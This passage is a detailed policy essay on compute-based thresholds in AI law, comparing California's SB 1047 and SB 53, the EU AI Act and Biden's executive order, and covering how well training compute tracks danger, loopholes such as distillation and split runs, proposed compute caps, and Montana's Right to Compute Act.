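| Conventional weather simulation | No developer duties, but possible checks by the computer's operator | Not covered | Not covered |
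| AI model trained only on weather records | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI model trained only on protein sequences | Covered | Unclear, probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| One general language model, trained in many stages by one company | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A thousand separate language models, each about a thousandth of the total | Not covered | Not covered | Not presumed to pose systemic risk |

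A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move among them over a few minutes. It then repeats the calculation for each of the next few-minute periods. El Capitan, a supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and would take a little under two years to perform 10²⁶. The forecasting program has no weights and learns nothing from data, so none of its operations count as training.

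SB 1047 could still have affected the simulation indirectly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the operator of a very large cluster would have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, ask about its business purpose, assess whether it meant to train such a model, and keep the records for seven years. A weather service renting the cluster would have gone through these checks even though it was not training a model. Biden's executive order similarly made companies report very large clusters, a requirement that Heim and Koessler describe as applying to mere possession of the machines.

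The critics have a point about these two clauses, which applied to computation regardless of its purpose, although they required only disclosure. Neither clause is in effect today.

A weather service might instead train an AI model on decades of measurements, as several now do. SB 1047 would have covered such a model at this size and cost, because the bill applied to any "artificial intelligence model" and did not require the model to be general. The executive order also applied to "any model" above the threshold. California has since narrowed the trigger in SB 53, which requires a frontier model to be a foundation model, meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that only predicts weather does not meet this definition.

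The EU reaches the same result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission emphasises language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Its examples of models outside the rules include ones trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to forecast weather, play chess or sharpen images. The same reasoning would apply at 10²⁶ FLOP.

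A protein model is harder to classify. Biologists can adapt one to predict a protein's shape, estimate the effect of a mutation or design a new enzyme, so it might count as adaptable to many tasks. But its training data and output are all of one kind. It probably isn't general-purpose under the Commission's test, because it can't generate ordinary language, though the guidelines allow exceptions for unusually general models.

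Excluding specialised biology models spares medical research but may miss a real danger, since help with biological weapons is first on SB 53's list of catastrophic risks. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler doubt that such a threshold works well. Specialised biology models need roughly a hundred times less computation than general ones, so any useful limit would cover many more laboratories. It is also less clear that more computation makes these models more dangerous.

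Horowitz's hypothetical model for curing cancer could be specialized or general. If it worked only on proteins, SB 53 probably wouldn't apply to it. If it could also write software and explain virology, its developer would have to publish the required reports but could continue the cancer research.

The laws treat small training runs differently depending on whether they improve the same model. If a company trains one model in twenty stages of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, California counts the total, 1.2 × 10²⁶. If it trains a thousand unrelated models with 10²³ operations each, it does about as much arithmetic, but no single model is close to the threshold. A law that regulated the amount of mathematics a company may do would treat both cases alike.

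SB 53 is less clear when different companies carry out the stages. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and another independently buys it and adds 2 × 10²⁵. The total is more than 10²⁶, so the finished model seems to be a frontier model. But whether a company is a frontier developer depends on the computation that it has used or intends to use itself, and neither company has used enough. The model could have no frontier developer, and nobody would have to file the reports. In Europe, the first company would already be above the lower threshold.

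### When a duty burdens the activity

Andreessen Horowitz replied to Wiener a month later. Its main answer to the distinction between trigger and conduct is that duties cost money, so attaching them to an activity burdens it. In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm objects to audits, yearly reviews and certifications under penalty of perjury. It says large companies have "armies of lawyers" for this work, while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. It also prefers punishing bad conduct under existing laws, which forbid building biological weapons or attacking computer networks.

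A rule can restrict an activity without banning it. A city that let anyone hold a demonstration but charged a million dollars for the permit would be restricting demonstrations. Defenders of thresholds therefore have to show that the duties are modest compared with the activity, not just that training remains legal.

A company that can fund the $140 million example run can afford to comply. If it spent $5 million a year on its framework, reports and lawyers, that would add less than 4% to the cost of the run, and less than half a percent to the cost of a run ten times as large. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is under 1% of the cost of the $140 million run. SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties for that run, up to $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have asked a court to have a dangerous model deleted.

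The firm's claim that SB 1047 would apply to many start-ups is weaker. The firm pointed to start-ups that had raised well over $100 million, but the bill's test was the cost of training a single model. The firm also counted at least three existing models above the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That threshold applied only to computation used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. Most of the computation for those three models was for original training, and none was known to have passed 10²⁶ operations. The firm was right that the bill then had no cost condition for fine-tuning, and legislators added one of $10 million later that month.

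A duty can change behaviour through reputation as well as money. Heim and Koessler, who support thresholds, note that Biden's order required companies to report the results of any tests of their models for danger, but did not require them to run such tests. They expected this to push companies strongly towards testing, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. Defenders welcome this pressure, so they can't also maintain that disclosure leaves companies exactly as free as before.

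A sharp threshold can also make companies stop just short of it. Many French labour rules start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that an unusual number of firms stay just below that size, although no French law forbids hiring a fiftieth employee. An AI developer whose next model would take 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations might similarly settle for 9.9 × 10²⁵. The duties evidently haven't held back the leading companies, which have gone well past 10²⁶, but smaller developers could behave differently.

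Andreessen Horowitz also mentioned that Apple and Meta had decided to keep some AI models out of the EU. Companies do withdraw products over regulation. But Apple blamed the EU's competition rules and Meta's dispute was mainly about its rules on personal data, neither of which has a compute threshold.

### From a trigger to a ban

Critics also reply that once a law has defined large training runs and required companies to report them, a legislature could ban those runs by adding a sentence. Andreessen Horowitz was particularly worried about SB 1047's proposed Frontier Model Division, a state agency that could have changed the threshold starting in 2027 with what the firm called "far too much unchecked discretion".

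Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10²⁵ threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, but not the duties that apply above it. The Commission could bring many more companies under the Act by lowering the number, which would be a real expansion of its power. It could not use Article 51 to forbid training, because the duties are in other articles that only the EU's legislators can rewrite. In California, even changing the number requires a new law.

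Bank regulation shows that thresholds can be loosened as well as tightened. After the financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision, including regular stress tests, for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion, leaving regulators some discretion over banks above $100 billion. The threshold did not become a ban on large banks in those years, and people came to regret raising it. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve's own review put part of the blame on the lighter approach to supervision.

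AI rules have also been both loosened and tightened. California's legislators removed a conditional ban on training from SB 1047 before passing it. They also cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped its requirement for independent audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Illinois later required audits, and both Illinois and New York made it unlawful for a large developer to train a frontier model without a current filing.

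That condition is easy to meet, but it is the kind of step the critics predicted. If a legislature later wanted the state to approve each training run, it could build on the filing system already in place. The reports would also help a regulator enforce a cap by showing which companies to watch. How much weight this concern deserves depends on how likely a cap is and whether it would be a mistake.

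## Whether a count of operations tracks danger

Even if the defenders are right that these laws regulate the training of large models and not arithmetic, a critic can still object that training compute is a poor guide to the harm a model could do. This is the point behind Ben Horowitz's cancer example.

Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it covers harmless cases, and under-inclusive if it misses harmful ones. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at Cravath, argue that rules based on a count of operations will always be both. They cite Governor Newsom's veto message for SB 1047, in which he complained that smaller, specialised models could be at least as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

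### Speed limits and blood alcohol

Many laws use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what lawmakers care about. In most American states, someone who drives with 0.08% alcohol in the blood commits an offence even if she drives perfectly. Speeding is illegal even on an empty road. Both laws are imperfect measures of danger, since an exhausted sober driver can be more dangerous than a slightly drunk one. People accept them because the police can measure speed and alcohol but can't measure how dangerous a driver is.

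To fault a compute threshold for counting operations rather than harm, a critic therefore has to show that it is a worse proxy than the ones people already accept. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the first full case that it is in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024). She accepts speed limits and blood-alcohol limits as successful thresholds, but argues that a fixed number suits quantities that follow a bell curve and change slowly, such as birth weights. Training compute does neither, because a few models use far more than the rest and the totals shift every year.

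The shape of the curve matters less than she suggests. A speed limit would work just as well if a few drivers went at 300 miles an hour, because stopping distance depends on speed, not on how many people drive at each speed. Her point about change is much stronger. A given amount of alcohol impairs drivers about as much as it did fifty years ago. If brewers found a way every year to make people equally drunk on a tenth of the alcohol, most drunk drivers would soon be under the legal limit, even though breathalysers still measured alcohol accurately.

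Researchers have also compared the blood alcohol of drivers who crash with that of drivers who don't. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, and Hooker found that none of the policies explained its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. A drunk driver can go to jail, though, while a developer above the American threshold mostly has to write reports. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds on this ground for duties such as registration, where wrongly including a harmless model imposes little burden. This is a good answer to the objection that thresholds cover harmless models, but it doesn't help with the dangerous models they miss, because making a duty lighter doesn't extend it to those models.

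### Small models that beat large ones

Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that outperform bigger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score by a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

These comparisons use parameters, but the laws are based on operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Falcon therefore had 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, the better model, but took only about five times as many operations to train. This still supports Hooker's argument, but less strongly.

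Gupta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at specialised models. They compare two programs that pick out objects in pictures, a skill with military uses such as targeting. A specialised model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a standard test, while a general model with 3 billion scored 73.4. They say the thresholds have "no basis in outcomes or technical reality". This is a fair warning that a dangerous narrow skill may need very little computation, but it goes too far as a criticism of laws aimed at general models.

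Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws describe the regular improvement in a model's next-token prediction as its developer adds compute, but that improvement doesn't reliably translate into a particular skill. Coding ability has improved fairly smoothly over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other skills have improved erratically. A legislature that wants to set its threshold just below the point where models become dangerous would need to predict when specific abilities will appear, which researchers do poorly.

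The number of operations doesn't reflect safety training either. Hooker points out that two models with the same total would be treated as equally risky even if the developer had trained only one of them to refuse dangerous requests.

### How fast the requirement falls

Hooker wrote before anyone had good measurements of how quickly newer models catch up with older ones. According to an earlier estimate covering 2012 to 2023, the pre-training compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about three each year.

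MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a much faster decline between 2023 and 2025 in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. For each of a range of levels, the researcher listed the models that had set a new low for the compute needed to reach it, and measured how fast that low fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

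These figures are uncertain. The results for individual levels in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and one reader objected that the result depended on two notoriously inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When the researcher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on the tests, which would exaggerate the decline.

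In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, who also worked on the earlier threefold estimate, put the decline at around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms.

If the compute needed to train a given ability falls tenfold a year, an ability that first takes 10²⁶ operations will take 10²⁵ a year later, which is no longer above even the European threshold. The same drop would take more than three years at a twofold annual rate and about seven months at a fiftyfold rate. On any of these estimates, a fixed threshold becomes outdated faster than legislatures usually rewrite laws.

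### Two models that caught up

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126 on it, and GPT-5 scores 150. Each pair below contains a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and a later model trained with far less than that which scored about as well.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Likely range |
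|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.7 | 135.1 to 142.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 | 135.3 to 148.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | 144.4 to 154.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |

GPT-4.5 took about 78 times as much computation to train as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released a little over five months later. Their score ranges overlap, so the scores suggest that gpt-oss-120b roughly matched GPT-4.5 but don't show that it was better. GPT-4.5 would count as a frontier model in California, but gpt-oss-120b would not. The smaller training run would also keep gpt-oss-120b outside the European presumption of systemic risk, even though it is an open-weight model.

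gpt-oss-120b scores well on a general index partly because it works through a problem at length before answering, which GPT-4.5 did not do. That score also doesn't show that the two models can recall the same facts. Smaller models tend to recall fewer, and someone trying to make a pathogen might need the missing ones.

The second pair depends on a more speculative estimate for Grok 4, which was probably inefficient for its size. But it is a bigger problem for the defenders, because the two models came from different companies. OpenAI is still a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, while Moonshot, a Chinese company, would have no duties under California's law unless another of its models had passed 10²⁶ operations.

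Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds from the GPT-4 era, argues that smaller models sometimes do well, but the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was less true by 2025. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship that August, was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixth of the total for GPT-4.5 and below the American threshold. According to Epoch's *AI software progress*, OpenAI had focused on further training a smaller model, and Epoch expected the company to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

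The defenders have a stronger case if they claim only that companies still need a great deal of computation to lead the field. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference through efficiency. Leaders can copy the efficient methods too and apply them to more chips. But since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months on Epoch's index.

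### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation explains some of this catching up. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used the outputs of its R1 model to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems and 62% on hard science questions, compared with 97% and 72% for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. Distillation therefore transfers a narrow skill more easily than broad knowledge. Ho guesses that it cuts the compute needed several-fold when a company wants a wide range of abilities, and by much more when it wants only one.

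The step itself takes hardly any computation. With about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, training the 32-billion-parameter model takes

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

which is less than a four-thousandth of what Alibaba had already spent on training it. Counting every operation in the smaller model's history would barely change its total. To cover such a model, a law has to take account of the stronger model that it learned from. New York's RAISE Act did this before legislators rewrote it on Californian lines, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. It covered any model that a developer had distilled from a covered one.

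### Computation at the time of use

Developers can also get better answers by using more computation when someone uses a model. The model might write out thousands of words of reasoning before it replies, or produce many answers and pick the best. Ansari found that neither the European Act nor Biden's order dealt with this computation, which engineers call inference compute. The state laws also count only the computation used in training.

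Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much training computation a developer can save by using more computation per answer. Using 100 to 1,000 times more per answer usually cuts the training computation needed by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more cuts it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

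At two operations per parameter for each token, a model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁴ operations for a 500-token answer. Using a million times as many operations on that answer would take 10²⁰, or about 70 hours on one H100, at a rental cost of roughly $140. Someone who needs a single answer to a dangerous question could afford that, even though a company with millions of customers couldn't afford it for every answer.

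Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take inference compute into account, but it is hard to see how a threshold on models could do so. The developer doesn't know in advance how much inference compute users will use on each query, and the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

### Closing the loopholes

Other gaps come from how the law defines a training run. A developer could add parameters to an existing model and continue training it, a technique called model expansion. It could also train several models separately, each below the threshold, and combine their answers. Hooker noticed that a developer could avoid the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order by keeping biological data to just under half of the training data.

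Lawmakers can deal with some of this by drafting carefully. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report. A compute law could similarly forbid developers to divide or relabel a training run to stay below a threshold. Such a rule would catch evasion, but it would not cover developers who stay below the threshold because they train models efficiently for legitimate reasons. OpenAI, for example, had good commercial reasons to make gpt-oss-120b cheap to train.

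Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjusting the count instead. They would raise it to reflect compute savings of up to tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model, and of 20% to 76% for model expansion. A distilled model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations might then count as 2 × 10²⁶. The adjusted total is a better guide to ability, but it includes operations that nobody performed. No cloud company could confirm it from its records, and developers would argue about the size of the adjustment.

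### Moving the threshold

Regulators can also change the threshold, as the European Commission is allowed to do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports giving them the power to change it quickly. It is less obvious whether they should raise or lower it.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the threshold must fall as training becomes more efficient, because models with catastrophic abilities will otherwise fall below it. That follows if a given level of ability is dangerous whenever it appears. But any fixed threshold will cover more models as prices fall and budgets grow, and lowering it would add many more. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶.

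Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise the threshold. The European Commission chose 10²⁵ operations because, it said, the abilities of models above that level "are not yet well enough understood". Once regulators have studied such models and found them safe, they no longer need reports on every similar one. If the aim is to watch for new abilities, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. A single threshold can't do that and also catch models that match last year's most dangerous one with less compute.

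Lowering the threshold will stop working at some point. A gaming card could perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations in a year. If the requirement kept falling tenfold a year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would be within reach of one such card in under five years. A government can't supervise every gaming computer, and *The Closing Window* accepts that rules based on compute would probably become unworkable at that point. This projection may be too pessimistic, since Ho would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept all of the teacher's broad abilities.

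Hooker suggests a relative threshold, under which regulators would each year examine the top 5% to 10% of models on an index that combines compute with other measures. The EU already uses a relative threshold to define the risk of poverty, an income below 60% of the median. Her scheme would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would always cover some models, even in a year when all of them were harmless. A developer also couldn't know before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors did.

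These changes keep the count of operations better matched to a model's ability, but they don't bring the law closer to regulating harmful conduct. A critic who objects to regulating ability at all would also object to the updated number.

### Testing what models can do

A law could require direct tests of a model's abilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and argues that regulators shouldn't use it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. It supports Heim and Koessler's approach, which uses compute only to select the models to test. If a weather model crossed the threshold, its developer would soon be released from further duties, while the developer of a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would face strict ones.

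This answers most of the complaint about over-inclusion. But if only models above 10²⁶ operations are tested, it still misses the same models as before. Testing every model would solve that problem but would burden thousands of small developers, which Scott Wiener said SB 1047's threshold avoided. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also opposes using tests as the main trigger, because no set of tests can cover every risk. In the EU, the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold is a partial solution, since regulators can use it when they learn of a small model with alarming abilities.

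Test results are much more closely related to harm than operation counts are, but they measure what a model can do, and a capability may never be misused. Most locksmiths, for example, can open other people's doors but never burgle anyone. Andrew Ng could accept that a test measures danger better than a count does and still object that a rule based on tests regulates the tool instead of its misuse.

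### Counting money instead

A legislature could also drop the count of operations and base coverage on the company instead of the model, using its revenue or what it spends on AI research. The states already rely in part on revenue, with their $500 million test.

A trigger based on research spending wouldn't weaken if training became more efficient. It would also cover everything a large laboratory does, including work on GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and experimental models that it never sells. Accountants already know how to check such figures, though companies could still relabel research as something else.

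Revenue alone is a much worse guide to danger than a count of operations. A supermarket chain earns far more than $500 million, while an AI laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell may earn almost nothing. Nobody could complain that a revenue test regulates mathematics, but earning $500 million is no closer to harming someone than performing 10²⁶ operations is. A critic who wants laws to address harmful conduct should therefore object equally to both tests.

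Combining the two tests lets the states exempt both the supermarket and the small laboratory from the fuller duties. Each added condition exempts some harmless companies, but it may also exempt dangerous ones and cannot bring any in. To cover those, a law needs another way to include companies, such as the Commission's power of designation, which gives officials some of the discretion that a fixed number was meant to avoid.

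## Caps on computation and the right to compute

Ben Horowitz's complaint about limits on "how much math you're allowed to do" would be accurate about a compute cap, but it is wrong about the threshold laws now in force. Several groups want governments to adopt caps, mostly through international agreements. Opponents of AI regulation have tried to pass state laws establishing a right to use computers, and Montana enacted one in 2025.

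### Reporting a cluster

Besides setting a threshold for training runs, Biden's executive order required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large enough computing cluster to tell the federal government where it was and how powerful it was. The rule covered machines in a single data centre, joined by a fast network, that could together perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. That takes about 100,000 H100 chips, which would draw roughly 100 megawatts.

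The rule applied even to owners who never trained a model, but it did not limit how much they could compute. The reports would mainly have shown officials where very large training runs could take place, which a government would need to know to enforce a cap. The reporting duty ended with the order in January 2025.

### Licences and caps

A licensing rule restricts computing more directly, since a developer may not start a large run until an official agrees. How much it restricts depends on the grounds for refusal. If the regulator has to approve every developer with adequate security, the licence is a safety rule with an application process. If officials can refuse without giving a reason, they can keep a developer below the compute threshold for as long as they like. Judge Fletcher objected to that kind of discretion in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case.

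*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI, four of which specify a cap. Two of those four, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would require a licence for training from 10²⁵ FLOP and forbid training above 10²⁷ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre wants to stop the development of both superintelligence and AI that matches people in all areas.

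Aguirre also campaigned for SB 1047, so critics who expect reporting thresholds to lead to bans can fairly point out that a prominent supporter of the thresholds wants a ban too. But he has argued openly for a cap on computation, and SB 1047 did not contain one.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* makes the fullest case for using the number of operations to decide when training must stop. Aviation regulators can calculate risk from a long record of crashes and known faults, but advanced AI has no such record. Officials can measure computation and act on it before a dangerous ability exists, whereas a safety report may arrive after the developer already has the dangerous model. The paper cites a forecast that leading laboratories could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028.

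The earlier paper is less definite about the number. It mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling in regulatory proposals, above which a training run would get "higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists 10²⁵ FLOP as a strict cap in the later one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets the lowest cap, 10²⁴. A low cap leaves more room for error in estimating how much computation a dangerous model would need. The costs and times below assume, as in the earlier example, that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed.

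| Proposal | Lower threshold (FLOP) | Cap (FLOP) | Cost of reaching the cap | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²², for monitoring | 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | 3 days |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None | 10²⁵ | $14 million | 1 month |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵, for a licence | 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion | 8 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵, for a licence | 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion | 8 years |

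If the largest runs of late 2026 are near 10²⁷ FLOP, the two highest caps would keep developers at roughly their present scale. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a cap at that level would have ruled them all out. The treaty's cap would rule out even gpt-oss-120b, the small model that matched GPT-4.5.

Miotti and Aguirre would also cap processing speed, Miotti at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and Aguirre at 10²⁰. Hardware running continuously at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would take about three years to perform 10²⁷ operations, so inspectors would have plenty of time to notice a forbidden run. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, they would have less than four months.

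### Finding the computers

A low cap is much harder to enforce than a high one. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite pictures reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. In one test, an automated classifier found every such site but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s uses the same sort of chillers as a hotel or a hospital. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside.

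Those hundred chips would need nearly 800 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but they could reach 10²⁴ in under ten months. To enforce the lower cap, governments would have to track the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible for new chips, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counted. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain untraced.

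Defenders describe large-scale training as a rare industrial activity. That description fits a cap of 10²⁷ much better than one of 10²⁴, because many universities and medium-sized companies could afford a 10²⁴ run, which costs $1.4 million. The draft treaty would also monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, which is two ordinary eight-chip machines.

Some proposals would build the limit into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests tamper-proof ceilings on the number of operations, and chips that work only with a valid licence. Horowitz's phrase fits this idea almost exactly, because unless someone also checked what the chip was computing, it would stop whether the work was for a weather forecast or a chatbot.

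### Uranium and cancer

Defenders of caps compare them to limits on nuclear material. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran promised to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%, a grade that power stations use and that can't explode. The agreement limited the amount because a country with a few times as much could enrich it further and make a bomb. Iran would have broken the limit by holding 301 kilograms, even if it planned to use all the uranium for electricity.

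Something harmless in small amounts can become hazardous in large ones, and a government may then restrict the amount without waiting to see what the owner does with it. A cap on training restricts an activity by its scale in the same way. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a rule about quantity must regulate the wrong thing.

But physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb takes, and the figure changes little from year to year, so the people who negotiated with Iran could calculate what 300 kilograms would allow. Nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a model that people can't control, and better training methods keep reducing the number, perhaps tenfold a year. People who propose caps therefore have to guess, which is partly why their numbers differ by a factor of a thousand.

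Critics answer that a cap stops beneficial work along with harmful work. Horowitz's question about a model for curing cancer is a serious objection to a cap, though it had little force against reporting laws. The laboratory could comply with SB 53 by publishing its reports and continue its work, but a cap would force it to stop, however careful it was and however harmless the model. Iran could buy reactor fuel from Russia, but if every country adopted the cap, a laboratory that needed a larger model couldn't lawfully get one anywhere.

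A cap would still allow some medical research with AI. Specialised biology models need much less computation than general ones, so most would stay below the higher caps, and a legislature could exempt them from the lower ones. Laboratories could also keep using general models below the cap. Efficiency gains would gradually make more uses possible under the cap, both medical and dangerous. If a government lowered the cap to prevent the dangerous uses, it would restrict the medical ones too.

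Some loss would remain, and defenders of caps do better to admit it and argue that it is worth bearing. Their case depends on how likely the next, larger models are to cause a catastrophe, and on whether a milder measure would prevent it.

### Villasenor's thought experiment

In 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, considered whether a cap would violate freedom of speech. In *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, published in Scientific American, he imagined a government ban on training or using AI models beyond a certain size.

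He separates whether code is expressive from whether someone runs it for an expressive purpose. Programmers may express ideas when they write the software for a driverless car, but once the car is on the road, its calculations only steer it, so governments can regulate them without regulating speech. At the other extreme, the artist Refik Anadol used AI to make *Unsupervised* for the Museum of Modern Art in New York, and the whole purpose of the computation was to produce art.

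A supporter of the cap would say that it targets computation, not expression. Large models have many uses unrelated to art or opinion, so any effect on artists would be incidental, and the benefit of avoiding the dangers of very large models would far outweigh that effect. An opponent would reply that the models causing the most alarm are those that generate text, images and music, and that the debate over who should hold the rights to such works is evidence of their expressive value. If producing expression is a main use of these models, a cap on them reduces expression directly.

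Villasenor leaves the question open. His example helps the opponent less than it might seem to. *Unsupervised* went on display in 2022, before any known model had been trained with 10²⁶ operations, so a cap at that level would not have affected it. When judges review a content-neutral limit, they usually ask whether people still have other good ways to communicate. Under a training cap, artists could still use every model below it and all the older tools. A limit on using models, which Villasenor also imagined, would restrict them more.

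The best precedent for opponents of a cap is probably the Minnesota tax on paper and ink. A newspaper could pay that tax and keep printing, but a developer could not pay to exceed a cap. If courts came to see language models as works of expression, a cap would burden that expression far more than a reporting requirement does.

### Montana's right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act*, passed on 16 April 2025, turns the objection to limits on computing into a legal standard. Its preamble objects that federal and state governments increasingly propose "far-reaching restrictions" on owning and using computers. The Act declares that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use technological tools.

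It protects "computational resources", which it defines as any tools, technologies, systems or infrastructure, digital or analogue, that help with any form of computation or with storing, sending or using information. Its examples include hardware, software, algorithms, sensors and cryptography. The definition plainly covers data centres and phones, and read literally it also covers slide rules, filing cabinets and pencils.

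The right covers only "lawful purposes", so a person who uses a computer for fraud can't rely on it. But if Montana banned training above 10²⁶ FLOP, the state could argue that such training no longer had a lawful purpose. By that reasoning the Act would never protect anyone, because every prohibition makes the prohibited use unlawful. A court would more sensibly ask whether the person's purpose was lawful apart from the disputed restriction.

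When a state or local rule restricts such use and infringes those rights, the government must show that the rule is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The interest must be one "of the highest order" in protecting the public, and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. This is close to strict scrutiny, the test that Michel Paradis wanted courts to apply to laws about the size of language models. But Montana's test applies to restrictions on the use of computers, so a company could invoke it without proving that model weights are speech.

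The Act lists four interests that count as compelling:

- making sure that the operator of critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk-management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially children, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
- preventing or stopping nuisances that data centres cause, in the common-law sense of the word.

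All four concern a particular use of computing or its effect on the neighbours, and none depends on how much computing someone does. This is close to Andrew Ng's principle that the law should regulate applications. The Act itself contains such a rule, under which anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure must adopt a risk-management policy. The bill originally required a way to shut the system down.

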